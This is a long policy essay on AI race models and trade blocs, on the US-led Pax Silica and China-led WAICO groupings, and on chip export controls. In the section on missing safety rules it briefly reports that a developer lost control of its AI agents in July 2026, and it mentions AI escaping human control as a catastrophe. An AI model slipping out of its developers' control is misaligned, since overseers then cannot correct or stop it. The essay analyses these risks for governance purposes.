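The boundary makes the race safer if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity. If enmity starts at 0.4 and the boundary doubles the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, safety improves as long as enmity stays below 0.8. If enmity rose to 0.5, for example, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe, and a longer lead doesn't make it any safer.

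It also matters how hostile the two sides were to begin with. Rivals with an enmity of 0.9 have little room to become more hostile, so doubling a lead of 0.2 would raise the leader's safety from 0.22 to 0.4 even if enmity went all the way to 1. In this model, a boundary does the most harm between states that might otherwise have got along. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.)

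A lead may also fade sooner than hostility does. Suppose the boundary doubles the lead to 0.4 and raises enmity from 0.4 to only 0.6. The leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Some years later the rival has built its own chip industry and the lead is back to 0.2, but enmity is still 0.6. Safety is now 0.33, lower than if the bloc had never drawn the boundary, so each hypothesis about blocs would have been right for a time.

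A bloc can also try to reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Sharing the benefits of AI, as O'Keefe proposes in *Chips for Peace*, could reduce enmity even with a state that never joins, because a rival that expects some of the gains has less to fear from the bloc's success. But if the bloc shares them only with states that accept its political terms, a rival that refuses those terms has as much to fear as before.

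### The number of teams and what they know

Fewer teams usually mean less danger. The effect is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, μ (mu), and find that with n teams each one chooses

s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and e are both 1, each team in a five-team race chooses a safety level of 0.2, while each team in a two-team race chooses 0.5. Merging the five teams into two would reduce the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore think encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to influence the number of teams.

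An AI bloc reduces the number of teams in the race only if its members combine their AI projects. A declaration on supply chains, for example, leaves that number unchanged. Having fewer teams also doesn't always make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. Extra teams can then make the race safer if capability matters much more to winning than risk-taking does.

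More surprisingly, knowledge can be dangerous. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a two-team race. The race is safer when μ is 2 instead of 1, because differences in capability matter more and cutting safety is less useful.

| Maximum capability, μ | Enmity, e | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
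| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and so do two teams that know they are close in strength. Two moderately hostile teams are safer in the top row if they know each other's strength, but in the bottom two rows they are safer if each keeps its strength secret.

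Governments cannot return to complete ignorance, and frontier developers publish test scores for the models they release. But a bloc influences how much outsiders know about its unreleased models. Keeping them secret may lead a rival to overestimate the bloc's progress, while revealing them may show the rival that it has nearly caught up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues wanted to know how far these results depend on an unrealistic assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins. They add luck, using a number m that they call decisiveness. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

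exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where exp is the exponential function. A state with an advantage of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5, and 98 percent when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to bring victory. When luck plays a large part, states would give up safety for little gain.

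Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In their main simulation, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information made the race safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was above. If luck matters, a state that learns it is far behind stops gambling, and two states that learn they are close gain little from cutting safety. So openness is most useful early in a race, when nobody knows which research will succeed. AI has probably become more decisive, since developers can now rely on more data and computing power to produce better models. If so, publishing exactly how close two rivals are could do harm, which is a reason to tell a rival about dangers and safety methods but not everything about capability.

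Secrecy has its own dangers, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving that they had them, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built up quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The case fits the model but does not test it, because the researchers chose it as an illustration.

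Another of their findings is bad news for a bloc that relies on being ahead. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In a second version, both states run risky tests during the race, and each chooses less safety because its own caution reduces only part of the danger. The second version fits AI better, because a developer a few months behind the frontier still trains and releases powerful models, and it could lose control of one however careful the bloc is in its own laboratories.

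The boundary between blocs may even make the laggard less careful. When both states know each other's capability and luck plays no part, the laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's. In the earlier example, the boundary lowers it from 0.3 to 0. The figures would be different if both sides' tests carried risk, but a state that considers a disaster no worse than its rival's victory has little reason for caution.

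The researchers also ask what happens if autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, an assumption they base on how the two kinds of state treat casualties in war. In that case, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. This means the values of democracies in a bloc will not be enough to keep them careful.

### Is a modest lead the worst of all?

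In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that it can.

In this model, the race takes place over many rounds. In each round, a state can use the technology or wait until it understands it better. If it doesn't wait, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands well enough to use more safely. States gain knowledge partly by chance, so one that is behind may catch up. The more powerful version doesn't always win, and a state that is behind can win by taking a gamble.

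If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard holds back and the race is safer than if the sides were tied. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard uses its best AI system before learning to control it. The leader may then rush too, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard caught up, it could get the same performance from a system it understood better, and both sides would become more careful.

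A bloc that excludes a capable rival could turn a close race into a modest lead and make the rival more hostile, while leaving it strong enough to gamble. According to this model, the bloc would do better to leave the race close, or to get so far ahead that the rival gives up. Chips for Peace and the entente both assume that a bigger lead is better, and neither considers that a bloc may have to go through a period with a small, dangerous lead before it gains a big one.

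By joining an export control or staying out of it, an ally can help the leader pull away or the laggard catch up. Stafford and colleagues discuss which of these other countries should do, but caution against treating their results as a general rule. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to stop both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology. In their model, greater enmity never makes the race safer, while almost every other factor can make it safer or more dangerous depending on the circumstances.

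Safety research can sometimes increase the overall risk. In one example, enmity between the two sides is fairly low, and each use of the most powerful version of the technology carries some chance of disaster. When that chance is just above 17 percent, the laggard finds it too risky and holds back. When safety research brings it just below 17 percent, both sides use the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Making the technology much safer than that does reduce the overall risk. A bloc that used its lead to make a dangerous model only slightly less dangerous might therefore encourage everyone to release it.

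*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models how a leader might persuade a laggard to stop racing. The laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as nuclear powers offered civilian technology to states that gave up the bomb. Both sides must prefer keeping the bargain to breaking it. When being ahead brings large rewards, such a bargain is possible only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. A bloc that plans to admit more states once it is safely ahead therefore cannot assume that its rival will still find an offer worth accepting, or that its own members will still want to make one.

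### Krugman's three trade blocs

Trade economists asked an earlier version of this question when they studied whether trade blocs lead towards free trade for everyone or away from it. Paul Krugman's *Is Bilateralism Bad?* (1991) models a world of many identical countries, each making its own distinct product. The countries form blocs of equal size. Members trade freely with each other, and each bloc charges outsiders whatever tariff benefits it most.

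In Krugman's model of trade blocs, people are best off when one bloc contains every country. Across a wide range of assumptions, he found that world welfare was lowest with only three blocs, rather than with many small ones. As blocs merge, trade becomes free between more countries, but members also buy less from outsiders, and each bloc gains the market power to charge higher tariffs.

Krugman's model does not show that three is the worst number of AI blocs, even if the world now has an American, a Chinese and a European one. He measured what people can afford to buy, and his model leaves out catastrophes such as an AI escaping human control. His blocs are equal in size and do not overlap, whereas the EU has signed the US-led Pax Silica Declaration. He also later argued that blocs do less harm when they join neighbours that would trade mostly with each other anyway.

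Armstrong and colleagues usually find that fewer teams are safer, so going from ten competitors to three should help, but in Krugman's model going from ten blocs to three makes the world poorer. An AI bloc could have both effects, reducing the number of reckless projects while making chips more expensive for everyone outside it.

The risk that a halfway stage with a few large blocs is worse than the start does carry over to AI. In Krugman's model, every merger down to three blocs makes things worse, and the benefits come only if the last few blocs also merge, so the most important mergers are those between rivals. Supporters of the stepping-stone hypothesis instead expect the world to get closer to a good arrangement each time a bloc grows.

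### Inside the bloc

The race models treat each side as one team with one plan, but several companies compete within each bloc, and this could change the answer. The lead in Armstrong and colleagues' formula is the gap between the two best teams, whichever countries they come from. If both are American, keeping chips from China does not widen that gap. The two companies would still be competing with each other, and a government that wanted them to use the national lead for testing would have to make both slow down.

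These race models also omit theft. A laggard that can steal an AI model does not need to gamble or to build its own chips, and the leader may not know how much of its lead is left. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. In the worked example, a bloc that thought its lead was 0.4 would choose a safety level of 0.4. If theft had already halved that lead, the rival could overtake the bloc while still taking some precautions of its own. Restrictions might also give states more reason to steal what they cannot buy.

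The least realistic assumption in these models is that teams know how safe they are. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.8 knows that its AI will work four times out of five. No developer of a frontier model can calculate this. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues could at least calculate that this was very unlikely, though some kept worrying until the first test. AI researchers have no comparable equation for loss of control, so a bloc could use its whole lead for safety work and still not know whether its safety level was 0.9 or 0.1. Two teams that are equally afraid of disaster may also do very different amounts of testing, and the one that underestimates the danger will tend to finish first.

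## What do the American and Chinese groupings require, and must countries choose?

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO can act as the single player assumed in the race models. Their founding texts impose few obligations on signatories, and hardly any signatory apart from the United States and China has a frontier developer to slow down. Joining either group had almost no downside for a government until the summer of 2026, when American officials began to argue that no country could belong to both.

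### Pax Silica's three texts

Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative with no founding treaty. The department has invited other governments to sign a series of texts, and a government can sign one without signing the rest.

The original Pax Silica Declaration dates from December 2025. Its first signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The initiative covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to semiconductors, factories and data centres. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* presents it as the first time that countries have organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets. LatestLY reported at the time that the State Department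 wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on a supplier that could stop deliveries to get its way. China had used its hold over critical minerals in this way earlier in 2025, to retaliate against American tariffs.

The Pax Silica Declaration has little force on export controls because it is not binding. The aim is to push partners towards joint projects and export controls, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But Japanese and Dutch law still determines whether those countries' machines may go to China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Pax Silica as a reversal of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. Pax Silica promises "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, and in March 2026, shortly after India signed, Carnegie found no licensing requirements attached to that promise.

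Taiwan, one of the most important suppliers, has not signed. It had only guest status at the beginning, as did Canada and the EU, according to the Elcano Royal Institute.

Published counts of the signatories differ, partly because the group kept growing. Yurieva reported 24 for June 2026, and ITIF counted 25 by August. The Elcano Royal Institute lists nine founding members because it includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which were not among the seven that signed in December. Counts can also differ in whether they include the EU, which is not a country.

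Pax Silica grew fastest in June 2026. Ten countries signed the Declaration in a single week, as officials met at the US Institute of Peace in Washington, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The State Department also published a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries signed. It covers access to AI, its development and use, and the digital infrastructure it needs. Its signatories also commit to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI, which extended the coalition's work to regulation.

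That commitment is symbolic, and a government that signed could still pass a strict AI law. But the Statement created an outer circle of partners that have agreed on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with Washington without signing the Declaration. States that sign the Declaration can take part in shared investments in AI projects. In August, the Statement had 35 signatures and the Declaration had 25, so at least ten countries had signed only the Statement.

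Some benefits that partners want do not depend on either text. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, drew attention to the AI Acceleration Partnership, a separate arrangement between the United States and the UAE. A country might therefore sign the Declaration mainly to improve its chances of a bilateral deal.

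The most recent text, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, has ten signatories, including India. The United States may want an inner circle with stricter duties, and ten states could agree on such duties more easily than 25. But the "shared endeavour" they declared is still closer to a statement of purpose than a rule.

### What WAICO's members sign

China chose a more formal instrument. In July 2026, 29 states signed an international agreement establishing an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and global governance on AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

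Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the American coalition Pax Silica existed, so WAICO did not begin as a reply to it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO's principles to an initiative that China announced in 2023. American chip controls are a more likely influence than Pax Silica. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* notes that WAICO emerged while Washington was tightening these controls, and that Beijing describes them as an attempt to keep a technological monopoly.

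SESEC's outline of the agreement mentions no test of a candidate's laws, political system or safety record. A Council makes decisions and can admit observers and set up working groups. A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Most of the others are in Asia, Africa or Latin America, and SESEC considers most members' technological capabilities limited.

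WAICO has three priorities. It will help members build their ability to use AI through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, and encourage members to build open-source tools together. It will also support the United Nations' work on AI. WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) reports, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. At the Shanghai AI conference that followed, developing countries were offered 5,000 AI training places, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

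WAICO's less conspicuous work on technical standards could bind its members most closely. Its functions include harmonising those standards and making AI systems work with one another, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. If a government's data centres, software and procurement rules all follow one standard, switching to a supplier that uses another is expensive. WAICO could therefore make members dependent on Chinese technology without forbidding them anything. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

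Members also have commercial motives. Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko expects WAICO to help Russia promote its AI products abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

### How many members, and since when?

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, after the founding members: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records these later signatures, and SESEC lists all 37 states. In late November, Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* put the number at 38 but did not name the extra signatory. That is plausible, since another state could easily have signed in almost four months, but the longest list of names has 37.

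The date the agreement takes effect is also uncertain. After signing a treaty of this kind, a state usually has to accept it under its own law and notify the depositary before it is bound. The depositary, in this case China, keeps the original and records who has joined. The Russian government has accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*.

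Klerk.ru reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November 2026. It gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may have confused a step in Russian law with the legal creation of WAICO. Treaties that create organisations normally need a minimum number of acceptances before they take effect, and Russia's acceptance alone doesn't show that WAICO has reached that minimum. Until China confirms a date, 26 November is reliable only as the date of the Russian decree.

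It is also unclear how WAICO will be funded. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the signing mentions neither a budget nor members' contributions, and in August the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. If China pays for most of it, other members will find it harder to outvote China in the Council, regardless of the agreement's terms on equality.

### Materials, norms and the missing safety rules

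The two groupings are rivals, but they focus on different areas. Pax Silica mainly concerns the materials and infrastructure that AI needs, while WAICO mainly concerns standards, training and access.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | International agreement that each state must accept |
| Who can join | Partners that Washington trusts | Any state |
| Signatories in August 2026 | 25 for the Declaration, 35 for the AI Opportunity Statement | 37 |
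| Main business | Minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres | Technical standards, training, open-source tools |
| What members hope for | Investment, American chips and a place in supply chains | Affordable AI, training and a voice in setting standards |
| Position on safety | Prefers growth to strict regulation | Lists safe and trustworthy AI among its aims |

A country could in principle sell minerals to American allies under the Pax Silica Declaration and send engineers to a WAICO training course without conflict. Conflict arises where the two groupings cover the same subject. A data centre, for example, has to run particular companies' chips and models, and technical standards influence which ones.

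Neither grouping appears to require anything of frontier developers. The Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement are not binding, so they cannot require developers to test models or report incidents, and the Statement tends to disfavor strict rules. WAICO could impose duties because it is based on a treaty. SESEC's outline of that treaty lists reducing risks among its aims, but includes no obligation to test a frontier model before release or to tell other members about a serious accident. If a Chinese developer lost control of its agents, as OpenAI did in July 2026, nothing in the outline would oblige China to warn Indonesia.

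The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese institute whose analysis China Policy summarises, describes a more ambitious WAICO. It says WAICO coordinates rules for classifying large models by risk and a joint response to deepfakes and cross-border AI attacks, and it mentions a special fund for training and computing infrastructure. None of this appears in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the signing or in SESEC's outline, so it probably describes what supporters hope WAICO will do. The Council could set up a working group on such matters, but it would still need developers' cooperation, and China is the only WAICO member with developers near the frontier.

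Pax Silica has some elements of a system for keeping technology from outsiders, and WAICO promises to share benefits, but neither asks its members to regulate frontier AI. Of these three commitments, which come from O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, regulation would most directly reduce the risk of an accident.

Pax Silica has so far widened without becoming stricter about safety, which counts against the stepping-stone hypothesis. But this does not prove the hardening hypothesis. The Trump administration already preferred light regulation at home, and the AI Opportunity Statement came three weeks before the WAICO ceremony, so WAICO's launch cannot have caused the statement.

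### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

Kazakhstan tested whether a country could belong to both groupings. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he attended the ceremony in Shanghai that made Kazakhstan a founding member of WAICO. According to the Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, the government hoped to gain partnerships and manufacturing jobs from Pax Silica and a voice in setting AI standards from WAICO.

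Kazakhstan has a lot to offer both sides. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and in 2026 it signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. (The two figures do not show which partner matters more, because the first is a ceiling for one project over several years and the second is a single year's investment in the whole economy.)

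Washington had welcomed Kazakhstan as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica and was alarmed by its second signature. In August Reuters saw a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", the draft said. It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China, but an American official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that partners could not have it both ways.

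This was a change from the launch of Pax Silica, when the State Department said the partnership was "not about isolating others". The draft was also stricter than the texts the recipients had signed. At least ten recipients had never signed the Declaration, so Washington was preparing to warn them about a commitment they had not yet made.

It isn't clear that the letter ever went out. The copy Reuters saw was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the State Department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

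By October, however, the State Department was publicly taking a similar position. The Korea Times quotes it as ruling out trusted partners that were "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". This shows that the policy was still in place, but not that the department sent the letter.

The objection had also changed between the August draft and the October statement, from membership, which anyone can check against a list of signatories, to substantive engagement, which Washington has to judge case by case. A country that joined WAICO but did little there might avoid the objection, while one that stayed out but worked closely with Chinese AI companies might not. The vaguer rule lets American officials make exceptions, but makes it harder for their partners to know what to avoid.

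Either version would be awkward to enforce against Kazakhstan. Members of Nordhaus's climate club profit from penalising an outsider, but if Washington expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, it would risk losing the mineral supplies it had recruited the country to provide, and China would be the obvious alternative customer.

### The countries in between

Hedging means keeping ties with rival blocs to avoid depending on either. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times that "everyone is hedging". But few countries have signed both agreements, and Reuters knew of none besides Kazakhstan. Most join one grouping and do business in the other, or stay out of both.

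| Country | Pax Silica Declaration | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Signed in June 2026 | Signed on 16 July 2026 |
| Singapore | Signed in December 2025 | Considering it in October 2026 |
| Indonesia | Not signed | Signed on 16 July 2026 |
| India | Signed in February 2026 | Not among the 37 signatories in August |
| UAE and Qatar | Signed in January 2026 | Not among the 37 signatories in August |
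| Oman | Not signed | Signed on 16 July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Not signed | Not among the 37 signatories in August |

Singapore appears to belong only to the American grouping, although some published lists show it in both. It was one of the first seven signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, but it is not among the 37 states that SESEC names as signatories of WAICO. In October The Korea Times still described it as considering whether to join WAICO. Klerk.ru counted a 38th signatory in November without naming it. That could in theory be Singapore, but nothing in the report suggests it is.

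Singapore's decision would be a harder test for Washington than Kazakhstan's. Singapore helped launch Pax Silica and attracts American AI companies, including Anthropic, which is setting up an office there. If Singapore joined WAICO, the United States would have to exclude a founding partner or admit that its rule has exceptions.

Indonesia helped to found WAICO, and has nickel and copper that American manufacturers need. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, wants to "be part of both" and choose the best system. If Washington refuses to admit WAICO members to Pax Silica, Indonesia could join only by leaving WAICO, which it has only just joined, without knowing how much American investment would follow.

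**India** has signed the Declaration and the San Francisco text and stayed out of WAICO, so it has formally chosen the American grouping, but it still has other options. Carnegie reports American concern about India's "deepening technology dependencies" on China, and also expects American products to face competition from India's own AI. A country can avoid taking sides by building more of its own AI, although few can afford to build a frontier model.

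Membership is a poor guide to a country's dealings with China, as the Gulf states show best. The UAE belongs to Pax Silica and not to WAICO, and Helberg praised it warmly in June. Yet Carnegie lists it among the traditional allies that increasingly work with China to develop their AI. Saudi Arabia has signed neither agreement. In September 2026, its AI company Humain unveiled a platform that runs on a Chinese developer's open model, and the kingdom also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Oman joined WAICO at the start.

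Even close American allies use both American and Chinese suppliers. Japan was among the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration and cooperates with Washington on advanced semiconductors. But Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, expects Japan to keep using cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk purposes.

China does not ask countries to choose. Its embassy in Washington told The Korea Times that the two powers should combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, explains China's openness less generously, saying that the United States already has a network of powerful allies while China has to win over "swing countries". Openness therefore suits the side with fewer allies, and China might become more selective if WAICO succeeded. Beijing is already considering limits on foreign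 access to some of its leading models, according to Reuters.

### Does exclusivity make a commitment credible?

The best argument for making countries choose is that it makes their commitments more credible. When a government signs a non-binding declaration, its partners learn little about what it will do later. If it also has to give up something valuable, such as a seat in WAICO, they have better reason to believe it. This matters most if Pax Silica members are to share secrets, such as weak points in their supply chains or how they protect model weights, because a single unreliable member could pass them on.

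Exclusivity would also make the threat of expulsion more serious. A country on good terms with both sides can ignore a warning from one because it can turn to the other. If an allied bloc later wanted to enforce safety rules, it would have more power over members with no alternative.

But requiring a sacrifice identifies reliable partners only if unreliable ones would have to sacrifice more. Japan would sacrifice nothing, because it never joined WAICO. Kazakhstan, which borders both China and Russia, would lose a lot by leaving, even if it carefully guarded every American chip. The rule therefore selects countries partly by geography and trade. It also misses the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which could pass American technology on to China without joining WAICO.

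If Washington made countries choose between Pax Silica and WAICO, each would choose the one that offered it more. Suppose Pax Silica is worth 10 to a country and WAICO is worth 6. If the country can join both, it gains 16. If it has to choose, it stays in Pax Silica and gives up the 6 from WAICO, and Washington gets the exclusive partner it wanted. But a country that values Pax Silica at 5 and WAICO at 8 would leave Pax Silica, taking its minerals or factories with it. Washington could therefore lose the countries to which it has offered least.

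For many poorer countries, China may be that side. It has given official grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the research lab AidData cited by The Korea Times. However, the money does not seem to depend on joining WAICO. Of seven leading recipients named in the report, Zambia, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya had signed the WAICO agreement by August, while Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh had not. This slightly weakens the case against exclusivity, because a country that left WAICO might keep its Chinese funding, although it might lose that funding if Beijing took the departure as an insult.

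An ultimatum also might not slow China down. Reuters describes the American aim as starving China of resources for advanced AI, but few of the countries in between control a resource that China cannot get elsewhere, and China dominates rare earth mining. In terms of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, pushing Kazakhstan out of WAICO would add very little to the American lead but could increase enmity. The Chinese embassy's complaint that Washington was politicising trade is mild evidence of this, although embassies routinely make such complaints.

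There is no sign yet that the threat has changed any country's decision. Kazakhstan still belonged to both groupings in October. The last eight named signatures on the WAICO agreement date from July, before Reuters reported on the letter, and at most one more state seems to have signed by late November. American pressure may have kept others away, but the countries most interested in WAICO had probably already joined.

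Credibility matters much more for some kinds of cooperation than for others, so Washington does not need the same rule for all of them. A government can promise not to resell advanced chips, let American inspectors into the data centres that use them, and keep Chinese equipment out of those buildings. It can do this even if its schools use a Chinese open-weight model and its engineers attend courses in Shanghai. Conditions on chips and data centres would protect what the United States most wants to protect, and would test a partner's behaviour directly. They would also require more work, because inspecting data centres is harder than checking a list of members.

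Some partners may resist even narrow conditions because the United States can change its terms. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that countries such as Britain and Germany, which lack powerful frontier models of their own, depend for access on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to American models gave them a recent reason to worry. A partner that gives up its Chinese options has no protection if American policy changes again, so Washington would have to make its promises more reliable before it could expect exclusive loyalty.

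The State Department's October wording allows a narrower rule. If "substantively engaging" means passing restricted technology to China, Kazakhstan can keep both memberships and Singapore can join WAICO. If it means taking a seat on WAICO's Council, both countries will have to choose.

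## Do chip export controls slow the race or deepen it?

Export controls give the American boundary most of its legal force. A company that ships a restricted chip without a licence risks prosecution, whereas a government can sign the Pax Silica Declaration without changing any laws. The United States has applied export controls to China's supply of AI chips since October 2022, which is long enough to ask whether they have lengthened the American lead and what drawbacks they have had.

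### How fewer chips could buy time for safety

Supporters of the controls expect them to leave Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips and therefore less compute. Those developers would then take longer to train each model, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The American lead would grow, and American developers would use the extra months to test their models and learn how to control them.

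*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) explains why governments use compute to govern AI. Officials can count chips and block sales to particular buyers, large data centres are hard to hide, and very few companies can make the best processors. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold.

A rough calculation turns a shortage of chips into a lead measured in time. Suppose that compute grows by the same factor every year on both sides, and that both use equally good methods. Then

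lead in years = log(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If compute grows fourfold each year and a rival has a quarter of the leader's compute, the rival reaches each level of capability a year after the leader. If the rival finds a method that needs only half the compute, its lag falls to six months, then returns to a year once the leader adopts the same method. These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation shows that a control has to hold down the rival's share of compute year after year, since a single year of scarcity does little if the rival makes up the difference in the next.

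### How the controls could backfire

Chinese companies can stockpile chips and equipment from the first rumours of a rule until it takes effect. Once foreign chips stop arriving, Chinese chipmakers have a large home market to themselves and use their earnings to develop better products. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made this argument when he lobbied for permission to sell to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). He had a commercial interest in those sales, but his argument may still be right.

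Developers who are short of chips also have more reason to look for efficient methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The example supports both sides of the debate, because DeepSeek needed relatively few chips, but they were an American design that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China until late 2023.

Beijing can retaliate by withholding something the United States needs. Chinese officials may also come to see each new export control as an attempt to hold their country down, and accept more risk to catch up. The race models represent this as greater enmity.

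Stockpiled chips weaken an export control in its first years, and the target country's own chip industry weakens it later. The control is therefore probably most effective in between, when the stockpiled chips are out of date and the new factories are not ready.

### The American rules of 2022 to 2024

Washington imposed its first broad chip export controls on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses such exports, updated them a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the original rule as covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.

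The 2022 rule restricted only chips that could both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, so Nvidia slowed its connections and sold it in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar adaptation of a newer chip. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test and judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip does each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The strictest limits began at a TPP of 4,800. The H100, which most American developers were then using, scores about 15,800.

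American law also reaches many goods made abroad with American technology, so Washington can stop TSMC, in Taiwan, from making advanced processors for a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that reach in December, when Washington also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

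Investigators had already found one serious leak in 2024. TSMC had made processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, that ended up in AI chips sold by the Chinese company Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories new procedures for checking their customers.

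### The Netherlands and Japan

The October 2022 rule would have achieved much less if only American companies had stopped selling chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories could have bought from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan, and American manufacturers would have lost sales for little benefit. Washington therefore spent months persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls.

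Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines. The Dutch government had withheld ASML's best machines from China since 2019. Neither government named China in its rules, but both agreed to restrictions that cost their own companies business.

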